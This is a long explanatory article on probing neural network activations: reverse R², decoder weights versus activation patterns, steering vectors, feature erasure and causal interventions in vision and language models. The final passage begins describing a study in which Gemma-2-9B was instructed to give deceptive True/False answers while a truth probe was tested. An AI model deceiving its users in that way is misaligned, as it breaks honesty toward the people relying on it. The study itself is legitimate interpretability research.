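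Five other vision transformers also had a higher reverse R² than their random copies, and the gap ranged from 0.145 to 0.235 across all six networks. Among three sizes of DINOv3, decoding R² rose from 0.855 in the smallest to 0.914 in the largest, while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The positions were easier to decode from larger networks but accounted for a smaller share of their activity. On 20,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, DINOv3 and CLIP (a network trained on captioned pictures) reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, compared with 7% to 11% for random copies.

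### When the untrained network scores higher

On three standard sets of pictures, each showing a single object against a plain background, the tests gave a different answer. These are the results for DINOv3, with the trained network first and the average of five random copies second:

| Pictures | Decoding R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 and 0.16 | 0.09 and 0.61 | 11% and 74% |
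| 3D Shapes | 0.96 and 0.96 | 0.11 and 0.67 | 15% and 72% |
| MPI3D | 0.85 and 0.61 | 0.19 and 0.40 | 53% and 42% |

By reverse R², the random networks look much more like linear world models than the trained network does. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that features like position, size and colour account for much of the variation in such simple pictures. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84. A random network whose activations stay close to its input therefore gets a similar score without having learned anything.

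The same control weakens the result for the cartoon scenes. The raw pictures, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, gave a decoding R² of 0.995 and a reverse R² of 0.17, which was 42% of the ceiling. DINOv3's advantage over random weights may therefore partly reflect structure already in the pixels that random layers scramble. A trained network needs to be compared with the raw input as well as with an untrained network.

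Transfer between styles is harder to explain in this way, and Kutluozen and colleagues consider it their strongest evidence that training organises activations by position. But some trained networks transferred little or no better than the random copies used as controls. The correlation across styles was 0.34 for CLIP and 0.31 for its random copy. For ResNet-50, an older type of vision network, the random copy transferred better than the trained one (0.46 against 0.27).

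The result also depended on how the researchers coded the features as numbers. In their main analysis, they coded cyclic features, such as hue, as the sine and cosine of an angle, and the trained DINOv3's reverse R² on 3D Shapes was 0.559 below the random average. When they instead numbered the values of every feature in order, it was 0.075 above that average. The difference from the random average changed sign in two of the six combinations of network and picture set. A reverse R² therefore describes a network only relative to a particular list of features and a particular way of coding them.

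### Predicting a network from a monkey's brain

Neuroscientists usually judge a vision network by how well its activations predict a brain's responses. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) also measured reverse predictivity, which is how well the brain's responses predict the activations of the network's units. They recorded from 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques looking at 1,320 pictures of objects.

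In the usual direction, predicting the brain from the network, good networks explained about 50% of the variance in the monkeys' responses. *Reverse Predictivity* reports that many units in the same networks could not be predicted from the brain. Muzellec and Kar found this asymmetry in four quite different kinds of network, but not between two monkeys, whose brains predicted each other about equally well.

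The units best predicted from the monkeys' neural recordings were also better than the worst-predicted units at predicting which objects people and macaques confused. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes the remaining units as components the brain does not appear to use. That is slightly more than the recordings show, because a few hundred sites sample a tiny part of the cortex, and a unit that cannot be predicted from them might still resemble neurons that nobody recorded.

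How a network distributes its variance also affects the result. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained vision networks with an extra penalty that controlled how quickly the variance falls from one principal component to the next. A steeper fall concentrates activity in fewer dimensions. In the steepest group, macaque recordings explained 29% of the variance in the networks' units, up from 12% without the penalty, but the networks became worse at predicting the macaque recordings. As in the simulation with weight decay, a change in training altered the share of activity that a fixed set of predictors could explain.

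### How much of a score comes from the regression

*Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* presents a stronger form of the concern that Schaeffer et al. raised in 2024 about linear mappings between networks and brains. It describes a case in which the most predictive models contradicted known properties of the brain circuit. It argues that linear regression gives higher scores to certain kinds of activations regardless of where they come from, so researchers who select networks by regression score keep finding those kinds of activations. The random copies of DINOv3 are a simple example, since their scores doubled when only the penalty changed.

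Two further results support this criticism. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared networks with very different designs and found that their scores on primate recordings had a standard deviation below 0.03. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) changed a network's weights while holding its outputs fixed, which could lower its score on 168 sites in the macaque inferior temporal cortex to 0.618 or raise it to 0.719. This range of 0.101 exceeds the 0.075 gap between the best and worst trained networks in the comparison. A regression score can therefore vary more between networks with the same outputs than between networks of different designs.

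The strict but accurate mappings that Thobani and colleagues recommend, which they call inter-animal transforms, can also be used to test models of the brain. Under these mappings, a model should be indistinguishable from another animal. Because any animal can be mapped onto any other, the test has to work both from model to animal and from animal to model.

They also measure whether a class of mappings is specific, meaning that it matches the same layer or brain area in different individuals without matching everything else. For each set of responses they compute

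s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity to the same layer in other individuals and b is the average dissimilarity to other layers. Suppose one-to-one matching of units gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, a moderately flexible mapping gives 0.2 and 0.6, and a very flexible one gives 0.1 and 0.2. The values of s are 0.25, 0.67 and 0.5. The very flexible mapping predicts best, but it also makes different layers look alike.

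Thobani and colleagues' experiments with copies of one network also matter for linear probes. The nonlinear step made linear mappings between copies less accurate, but the copies were close to linearly related again in the weighted sums of the next layer. The researchers call this zippering. Whether two networks seem to share a linear organisation therefore depends partly on whether a researcher records before or after the nonlinear step.

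### Curved and overlapping features

A network can organise its activations around a feature and still fail the tests of Kutluozen and colleagues. Lee and colleagues list several features that researchers have found arranged along curves, including days of the week and months in circles, and numbers in addition problems in a spiral. Suppose a layer places the seven days at equal distances around a circle and encodes nothing else. A linear encoder that receives the day as a number from 0 to 6 has an R² of only 0.33, because a straight line cannot fit a circle. If it instead receives the sine and cosine of the day's angle, its R² is 1. Someone who had not thought of a circle would conclude that the layer mostly represents something other than the day.

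In the opposite failure, a linear decoder cannot recover the features even though the activations are a perfectly linear function of them. This can happen in superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer of two units represents three yes-or-no features, and each feature adds its own vector when present: (1, 1) for the first, (3, 0) for the second and (0, 3) for the third. A linear encoder has an R² of 1, and all eight combinations of features produce different activations. But the first feature alone gives (1, 1), which lies on a straight line between (0, 0), when no feature is present, and (3, 3), when only the other two are. Any weighted sum of the two units at (1, 1) falls between the sums at those two points, so no threshold can separate it from both, and a linear decoder cannot always detect the first feature correctly.

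Superposition can also make a decoder look more accurate than it is. If the third feature never occurs in the training examples, the second unit's activation is 1 whenever the first feature is present and 0 otherwise. A decoder that relies on this unit makes no errors until the third feature occurs and causes a false positive. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found failures of this kind in simulations where every feature had appeared in training but some combinations had not.

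By one estimate, if a layer represents a million features and 100 are present at a time, a nonlinear method can recover them from about 920 dimensions, but a linear decoder needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000. These figures come from formulas that leave out constant factors, so they indicate how fast the requirements grow more than the exact limits. For each input, the nonlinear method searches for the smallest set of features that explains the activations, and it needs to know each feature's vector. With the true vectors, it was nearly perfect on new combinations of features, but existing methods could not learn the vectors well when there were many features.

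It is less clear how often superposition defeats linear probes in practice. In tests on Pythia-70M, a small language model, the search with learned vectors was the only method without labelled examples that beat an ordinary probe of the raw activations. Results from vision are more direct. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into many rarely active parts, before fitting linear regressions from vision networks to human brain scans. This raised the regressions' scores by 13.9% for one network and 3.5% for another, so the original activations held some information about the brain's responses that a linear mapping could not extract.

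## Do a decoder's weights show which activations carry the feature?

A linear decoder's weights don't reliably show which activations carry the feature. Neuroscientists often took a large weight as a sign that a voxel carried the feature, but *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that voxels unrelated to the feature can get large weights, while voxels that carry it can get small ones. A surgeon who used a weight map to decide where to cut could therefore damage the wrong tissue and miss the intended target.

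### A weight that cancels noise

Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1's activation is s + d, where s is a noun's grammatical number (−1 for singular, 1 for plural) and d depends on something unrelated, such as whether the noun comes early or late in the sentence. Unit 2's activation is d.

| Noun | s | d | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, early | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
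| Singular, late | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Plural, early | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Plural, late | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Unit 2 has the same activations for singular and plural nouns, so it holds no information about number. Unit 1 holds some, but its activations also depend on position, so a decoder that uses unit 1 alone with a threshold of 0 gets only two of the four nouns right. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 removes the effect of position and leaves only number, so the best linear decoder has weights (1, −1). A researcher can conclude from these weights only that at least one of the two units carries the feature.

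The uninformative unit can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two groups differ on average only in the first channel, but the best decoder gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Using both channels raises the correlation between the decoder's output and the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

To find out which units carry number, a researcher can calculate how each activation changes when number changes, which is the activation pattern. This means multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, which contains each unit's variance and the covariance of each pair of units. Here the variances are 5 and 4, and the covariance is 4:

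unit 1: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1

unit 2: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The pattern is (1, 0), so only unit 1 carries grammatical number. An encoder leads to the same conclusion, because unit 1 averages −1 for singular nouns and 1 for plural ones, while unit 2 averages 0 for both.

### The general formula

For any linear decoder, Haufe and colleagues compute the patterns as

A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

where W has one column of weights for each of the decoder's outputs, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and Σ_ŝ is that of the outputs. Each column of A is the activation pattern for one output. With a single output, ŝ = w·x, the formula becomes

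a = Σₓw / variance of ŝ

which is each unit's covariance with the output, divided by the output's variance.

The formula assumes that the activations are a sum, x = aŝ + ε, in which the remainder ε is uncorrelated with the decoder's output ŝ. Only one pattern a satisfies this for a given decoder. If the decoder has several outputs, none may be a weighted sum of the others. The formula does not assume that the decoder is correct, so the pattern describes whatever the decoder's output tracks. If the decoder has learned position instead of number, the pattern shows which units carry position. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest checking a decoder's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

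For a two-valued feature y and a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the weights are w = Σₓ⁻¹Cov(x, y), which gives

Σₓw = Cov(x, y) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here p is the share of plural nouns, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for plural and singular nouns. The pattern is therefore proportional to the class-mean difference, μ₁ − μ₀, which a researcher can calculate without fitting a decoder. Haufe and colleagues accept that in this case, decoding improves prediction but adds nothing to what analyzing each unit separately would show. With a penalty on the weights or with logistic regression, the pattern is no longer exactly proportional to the class-mean difference.

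They tested the formula on 100 artificial data sets with 64 channels in a square grid. The signal was in the upper left and lower left corners, and a stronger distractor was in the upper left and upper right. Their logistic regression decoders all put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal. The weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 without a penalty and at most 0.76 with one, while the computed patterns correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99. The misleading weights were also highly stable from one data set to the next, so repeating the experiment would not have shown that they were misleading.

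### Penalties and correlated features

Ridge regression in effect adds a constant, λ, to the variance of every unit. The weight vector is then proportional to (Σₓ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where I is the identity matrix. In the two-unit layer, this gives:

| λ | Weights, rescaled so that unit 1 has a weight of 1 | Nouns classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | (1, −0.80) | 4 of 4 |
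| 10 | (1, −0.29) | 2 of 4 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 2 of 4 |

A stronger penalty turns the weight vector towards the pattern, but the decoder loses its ability to cancel the effect of position. Researchers usually choose the penalty that gives the best predictions, so they have no reason to expect the resulting weights to match the pattern.

The lasso, a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, causes a different problem by setting many weights to zero. If two units both have the activation s, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) predict number equally well and have the same lasso penalty. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that the lasso may arbitrarily select one unit, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the other does not carry the feature. The pattern is (1, 1) for all three sets of weights. Researchers who believe that only a few units carry a feature can instead apply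 the lasso to the pattern, by using the decoder's output to predict each activation.

Encoders have a similar problem when their features are correlated. Suppose a unit's activation equals the length of a word's stem, and the encoder receives the lengths of the whole word and its ending. The encoder predicts the activation perfectly with weights of 1 and −1, even if the ending's length is unrelated to the stem's and therefore to the activation. In an example from Kriegeskorte and Douglas, a voxel responds only to faces, but an encoder without a feature for faces might still predict the voxel's activity from other descriptors that together capture the contexts in which faces appear. Penalties can also shrink the weight of a relevant feature to almost nothing, as they do in decoders.

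Encoders keep one advantage over decoders. An encoder without a penalty gives weights of about zero to a unit that is unrelated to every feature on the list, whereas a decoder may give that unit a large weight to cancel noise. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend relying on accuracy instead of weights for both encoders and decoders. For example, to locate a feature in the brain, researchers can fit a separate decoder to each small region and compare their accuracy.

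### How far apart the vectors are in language models

In November 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the vectors for 150 decoders it had trained to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would lead the model to the right answer. The decoders covered 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The researchers fitted each decoder five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. They compared vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

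| Median cosine | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and class-mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weight vector and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Least similar two of the five weight vectors | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Least similar two of the five patterns | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first row is close to what the algebra predicts, so it mainly confirms that the least-squares result also holds approximately for penalized logistic regression. The second row is an empirical finding about these decoders. The typical angle between the weight vector and the pattern was more than 70°, compared with 45° in the two-unit layer.

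But a low cosine can also arise when every unit the decoder uses carries the feature. For example, two uncorrelated units might have variances of 1 and 100 within each group, and averages that differ between the groups by 1 and 10. Both units carry the feature equally clearly. The best weights are proportional to (1, 0.1) and the pattern to (1, 10), so the cosine is only 0.2, even though the decoder cancels no noise. If both units are first rescaled to the same variance, the two vectors coincide. The researchers rescaled the activations to fit the decoders, partly to keep a few high-variance dimensions from dominating, but they compared the vectors on the original scale. Repeating the comparison on the rescaled activations would show how much of the gap comes from noise cancelling.

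Other studies have found much smaller gaps. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression weights with class-mean differences for two traits. The average cosine for compassion was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model, and for honesty it was 0.94 and 0.80. The cosine was lowest where the two groups overlapped most. The researchers attribute this to the decoder turning its boundary to classify as many examples as possible correctly. The gap therefore has to be measured for each feature and decoder.

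### Angles between concepts

Some researchers treat weight vectors as the network's representations of concepts and compare the angles between them. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does this for six moral categories from psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear decoder for each category and layer on 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral. For every category, the decoder at the best layer reached 100% accuracy, so accuracy could not show how the categories relate to one another. The linear representation hypothesis is the justification for using the weights instead. If it holds, a decoder's weight vector, which is at right angles to its boundary, should show how one concept relates to another.

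In a middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, a small language model, the weight vectors for the six moral categories had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral features such as tense and sentiment. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that the model distinguishes the moral categories but also represents something they share.

Two decoders' weight vectors can overlap even when the features they decode are unrelated. Suppose three units have the activations a + d, b + d and d, where a and b are the features. The best decoders for a and b have weights (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). These weight vectors have a cosine of 0.5 because both decoders subtract the third unit to remove d. The features' activation patterns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a cosine of 0.

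Reblitz-Richardson repeated part of the analysis with class-mean differences. The average cosine between these differences and the weight vectors was between 0.67 and 0.72, depending on the category. The moral categories overlapped more when measured by mean differences, with an average cosine of 0.41 in the first layer compared with 0.22 for the weights. As with the weights, the categories did not fall into the two groups that the psychological theory predicts. Both methods therefore support the conclusion that the categories share a component. Reblitz-Richardson reports the contrast with non-moral features only for weight vectors, so that finding still depends on using weights.

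The analysis of moral dilemmas also needs the activation pattern. Reblitz-Richardson trained decoders for 15 kinds of dilemma, each a conflict between two of the categories. At the best layer, the two categories' weight vectors accounted for an average of 12% of the squared length of a dilemma's weight vector, compared with 4% for pairs of categories not involved in the dilemma. Reblitz-Richardson attributes most of the rest to structure specific to the conflict and concludes that the model represents moral tension itself. But some of the remaining 88% could come from weights that cancel unrelated variation, or from chance regularities in the 16 sentence pairs used to train each decoder. Most of the weight vectors changed little under resampling, which makes chance a less likely explanation but does not rule out noise cancelling.

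Claims about what the decoders can predict don't require the pattern. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the single-category decoders to the dilemmas, the decoders scored the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 95% of pairs for every category. That result is about the decoders' outputs, so it holds whatever the individual weights mean.

### Detecting a concept and steering a model

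The weight vector is the natural choice for detecting a concept, because cancelling noise makes detection more accurate. Researchers also steer language models by adding a vector to their activations, for instance to make the output more positive, and they often use a decoder's weights as that vector.

The two-unit layer suggests why the pattern may work better. A singular noun late in the sentence has the activations (1, 2). Adding (2, 0), a multiple of the pattern, gives (3, 2), the activations of a plural noun in the same position. Adding the weight vector, (1, −1), changes the decoder's output by the same amount but gives (2, 1), which also changes the part of the activations that depends on position. If the next layer uses position, steering with the weight vector has a side effect.

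Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of vectors, from a weight vector that cancels noise to the class-mean difference. They produced the range by changing λ in steps, as in the table for ridge regression. They tested vectors for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. So that a vector wouldn't appear to steer better just because it disturbed the model more, they compared steering effects at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

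In all six combinations of model and concept, the best vector for steering was closer to the class-mean difference than the best vector for detection. The best detectors scored 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the class-mean difference scored only 0.60 to 0.89. The steering results depended on the concept:

| Steering effect | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
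| Best detector, relative to the class-mean difference | 21–64% | 99–111% |
| Gain of the best intermediate vector over the class-mean difference | At most 9.6% | 27–56% |

For sentiment, the best detector was about as good for steering as the class-mean difference, and an intermediate vector was better than either. This exception arose largely because Sadeghi and Becker used different kinds of text to fit the vectors and to steer the models. When they used matching texts, the intermediate vector's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. They calculated their weight vectors from means and covariances, so the results may not apply exactly to decoders trained in other ways.

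Weights and patterns also need different treatment when researchers transfer them between models. If a unit's activations were all ten times larger, its entry in the pattern would be ten times larger too, but its weight would be ten times smaller. To move a steering vector from model A to model B, Sadeghi and Becker therefore used a linear map from A's activations to B's. For a weight vector, they used the transpose of the map from B to A. Transferred weight vectors kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance score of the target model's own detector, while transferred class-mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. The weight vectors did better in 11 of 12 cases, and in 9 of 12 on a scale that corrects for the detectors being close to a perfect score.

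*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* suggests that logistic regression weights may be preferable when the two groups are hard to separate, but the results for truthfulness suggest the opposite. Logistic regression also supplies a threshold for deciding which tokens need steering. A researcher could use logistic regression to choose the tokens and the class-mean difference to change their activations.

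Steering with the class-mean difference is not reliable either. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested it on 36 data sets and found that it had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all examples. It worked best where the two groups were clearly separated along the class-mean difference. A stable average can also hide differences between inputs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* built a separate vector for each question from the reasoning activations that had and had not led to the right answer, then turned a model's activations towards that vector. This raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%. Using the average of these vectors over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%.

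## Does the network use what a probe finds?

Researchers disagree about which probe to use, but they agree that a probe fitted to recorded activations can only show that the activations correlate with a feature. To find out whether the network uses that feature, they have to change something and see how that affects the output.

### Features that the task does not need

The gap between decodable and used is not just a theoretical worry. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For one group of networks, they kept only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the answers apart. They trained a comparison group on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then fitted the same multilayer decoder to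 both groups, and repeated the procedure for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. These are the decoder's scores for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence, where guessing would give 50%:

| Feature | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on pairs in which the feature never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
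| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When the networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to about 63% but was again almost the same in both groups.

This experiment has a weakness, because training on only past-tense sentences does not push a network to discard tense. To avoid this problem, Ravichander and colleagues ran a second experiment in which networks judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, somewhere after the first position, so that it varied during training but never helped with the task. A decoder with either 10 or 1,000 hidden units still detected the "c" well above chance. The decoder's accuracy was lower for smaller networks, which suggests that networks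 with spare capacity retain more information that their task does not require.

### What a probe implies about causes

Neuroscientists often cannot intervene, so they have worked out what they can conclude from a probe without an intervention. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) gives rules for experiments in which the experimenter chooses the stimulus at random. The random choice rules out other explanations for an association between the stimulus and a unit's activation, so an encoder that finds one has found an effect of the stimulus.

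The rules combine two tests. The encoder tests whether the unit's activation depends on the stimulus at all. The decoder tests whether adding the unit to all the other recorded units improves the prediction of the stimulus.

| Activation depends on the stimulus | Unit improves the decoder | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The unit is affected by the stimulus, directly or indirectly |
| Yes | No | The stimulus affects the unit only through other recorded units |
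| No | Yes | The stimulus does not affect the unit, but the unit helps to interpret others that it does affect |
| No | No | The unit is irrelevant to the experiment |

A decoder alone supports none of these conclusions. In the two-unit layer used earlier to explain decoder weights, grammatical number has no effect on unit 2, but unit 2 still improves the decoder by cancelling the effect of the noun's position. Conversely, if number changes unit A, and unit A then changes unit B, a decoder that already includes A may gain nothing from B, even though number affects both.

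The rules depend on faithfulness, the assumption that every statistical independence in the data reflects the causal structure rather than coincidence. This assumption is riskier for an artificial network than for a noisy brain recording. If two units both copy grammatical number exactly, a decoder that has one gains nothing from the other, so the second row of the table would wrongly describe both as indirect effects. Most probing studies also do not meet the condition about the stimulus. Plural nouns in ordinary text differ from singular ones in meaning and context, so a researcher would need pairs of sentences that differ only in number.

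These rules support conclusions only about how the input affects the activations. Whether a network uses a feature depends on how the activations affect the output, and Weichwald and colleagues' rules for that case are weaker. If a unit is unrelated to a person's response, an encoder can rule it out as a cause. If the two are related, unrecorded activity might be causing both, and neither an encoder nor a decoder can show whether the unit is a cause.

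### Editing activations with a decoder

Researchers can test whether an artificial network uses what a probe finds by changing the network's activations. They can use an encoder to choose individual units to switch off, or a decoder to find a vector along which to change a whole layer's activations.

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used decoders to edit grammatical number in a recurrent language model, which processes a sentence one word at a time. In the sentences tested, several words separated the subject from its verb, often including a misleading noun. Decoders applied to the model's upper layer identified the verb's number with about 90% accuracy in sentences where the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, and about 62% where it did the reverse. In the second group, the number signal was already poor when the model processed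 the subject.

They therefore paused the model just after the subject, compared the decoder's prediction with the correct number, and moved the activations a small step that reduced the decoder's error. For a logistic decoder, such a step is

x′ = x + η(y − p)θ

where y is 1 for singular and 0 for plural, p is the decoder's probability of "singular", θ is its weight vector and η sets the size of the step. The model then read the rest of the sentence as usual. It preferred the correct verb in 85.4% of ordinary sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of nonsense sentences with the same grammar, up from 70.7%.

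The test set contained only 41 ordinary sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so the gains amount to 3 ordinary sentences and 18 nonsense ones. Still, an improvement is more convincing than equal damage would be, because a random disturbance can easily make a model worse but seldom better. Giulianelli and colleagues also found that the edit hardly changed how well the model predicted words in general.

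### Erasing a feature

The alternative to correcting a feature is to delete it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if BERT relies on a feature to predict words, erasing the feature should make its predictions worse. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the feature from a layer's activations.
2. Subtract from the activations everything the classifier responds to, using the kind of projection that Lasri and colleagues later applied to grammatical number.
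3. Fit a new classifier to what is left and subtract again. Stop when a new classifier does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining activations to the rest of the network and count how many words it still predicts correctly.

The two-unit layer shows why one round may not be enough. Its activations are s + d and d, where s is grammatical number and d depends on position, and the decoder's weight vector is (1, −1). Projecting out this vector changes both activations to d + s/2, and a suitable threshold on that value still classifies three of the four nouns correctly. A second round projects out (1, 1), which sets both activations to zero and so erases position along with number. Projecting out the activation pattern, (1, 0), would have erased number in one round and left position intact.

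Elazar and colleagues used two controls to detect side effects of removing a feature. In the first, they removed as many random directions as they had removed for the feature, to measure the damage from losing that many dimensions. In the second, they gave the model the feature's correct labels and retrained its last step. If accuracy recovered, the loss of the feature could account for the damage.

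BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any erasure, in a version of the task where the word itself was visible in the input. Erasing features from its last layer gave these results:

| Feature | Decoder's accuracy | Vectors removed | Words predicted after erasure | Words predicted after removing random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
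| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The start of a phrase is the clearest example of a feature that BERT doesn't use. A decoder identified it with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but erasing it did not harm BERT's predictions. Erasing part of speech did far more damage than removing random vectors, making it the clearest example of a feature BERT uses. Across the six features, the decoder's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasing them, but six are too few to rule out a relationship.

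Elazar and colleagues count grammatical relations as important for predicting words, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Erasing the relations removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing random vectors did nearly as much damage. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, both procedures left accuracy at 4.67%. By their own criterion, this second test gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

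Erasing a feature can also show where a network uses it and for which predictions. When the word to be predicted was hidden, erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT predicted unrelated content words in place of small grammatical words, such as "rotate" instead of "and". Erasing the tags did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, whereas decoders could extract them accurately only towards the last layers. A feature therefore does not always matter most in the layer where decoders extract it best.

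*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (May 2026) is a much larger survey of this kind. It covers three networks trained on EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up at the scalp. The researchers tested 63 features that clinicians and neuroscientists already used, such as the strength of a certain brain rhythm, in every network on five medical tasks, which makes 945 combinations. Linear decoders recovered the feature in 847 of them, and in 648 of those, erasing it also made the network significantly worse at its task. In the other 199, or 23% of the decodable cases, the researchers found no such evidence that the network used the feature.

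Their method of erasure needs only one round because it projects out the covariance between the activations and the feature. When the feature is a single number, that covariance is the vector an encoder would find. In effect, they used decoders to identify candidate features and something close to an encoder to erase them. The count of 648 is probably too high. Many EEG features are correlated, so erasing one also removes part of the others, and the network may depend on only one of them. Random vectors are a weak control for this because they tend to account for less of a layer's activity than vectors related to any real feature.

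### Checking the intervention itself

An intervention can mislead by changing too little as well as too much. If information about the feature survives, the network may keep using it, and the feature will seem unimportant. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both failures. They trained separate "validation" decoders on data that wasn't used to design the intervention, then applied them before and after the intervention.

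Completeness is 1 if the validation decoder's probabilities for the target feature match the intended ones exactly, and 0 if they are as far away as possible. After switching a noun from singular to plural, the decoder should give "plural" a probability of 1. After erasing number, it should give both values 0.5. Selectivity is 1 if the probabilities for an unrelated feature have not changed, and falls towards 0 as they change more. Reliability combines the two:

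reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

This average stays low if either score is low. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a reliability near zero.

Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "The boy with the keys … the door", with the verb left blank. The target was the number of the subject, "boy", and the unrelated feature was the number of "keys". In the last layer, each method did best with these scores:

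| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching number with linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Switching number with a multilayer decoder (best of three methods) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Erasing number in rounds, as in *Amnesic Probing* | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Erasing number with a single optimised projection | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The linear switching method used the same classifiers as the erasure in rounds, but moved the activations across each classifier's boundary instead of flattening them onto it. BERT normally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time, and after most versions of this switch it almost always chose the wrong one. This is strong evidence that BERT's last step depends on whether the subject is singular or plural.

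A completeness of 0.33 means that, after erasure, the validation decoder still gave one of the two values a probability of about 0.83 on average. Part of the problem may lie in the validation decoder. Every English subject is either singular or plural, so the decoder was never trained on activations that encode neither, and its outputs for them may mean little. Canby and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the idea of erasing a feature rather than in any one method. It is also a reason for some caution when a feature seems unused after erasure, and for repeating the test by switching the feature's value.

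*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies these criteria to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and reports that a new editing method achieved perfect completeness and was more reliable than earlier methods in most tests.

### A truth probe taken apart

A network can depend on a probe's vector even if it doesn't use most of what the probe responds to. In September 2026, *Decodability is Not Causality* examined a linear probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. The researchers showed the model factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". Projecting the probe's whole vector out of one layer changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model depended on something along that vector.

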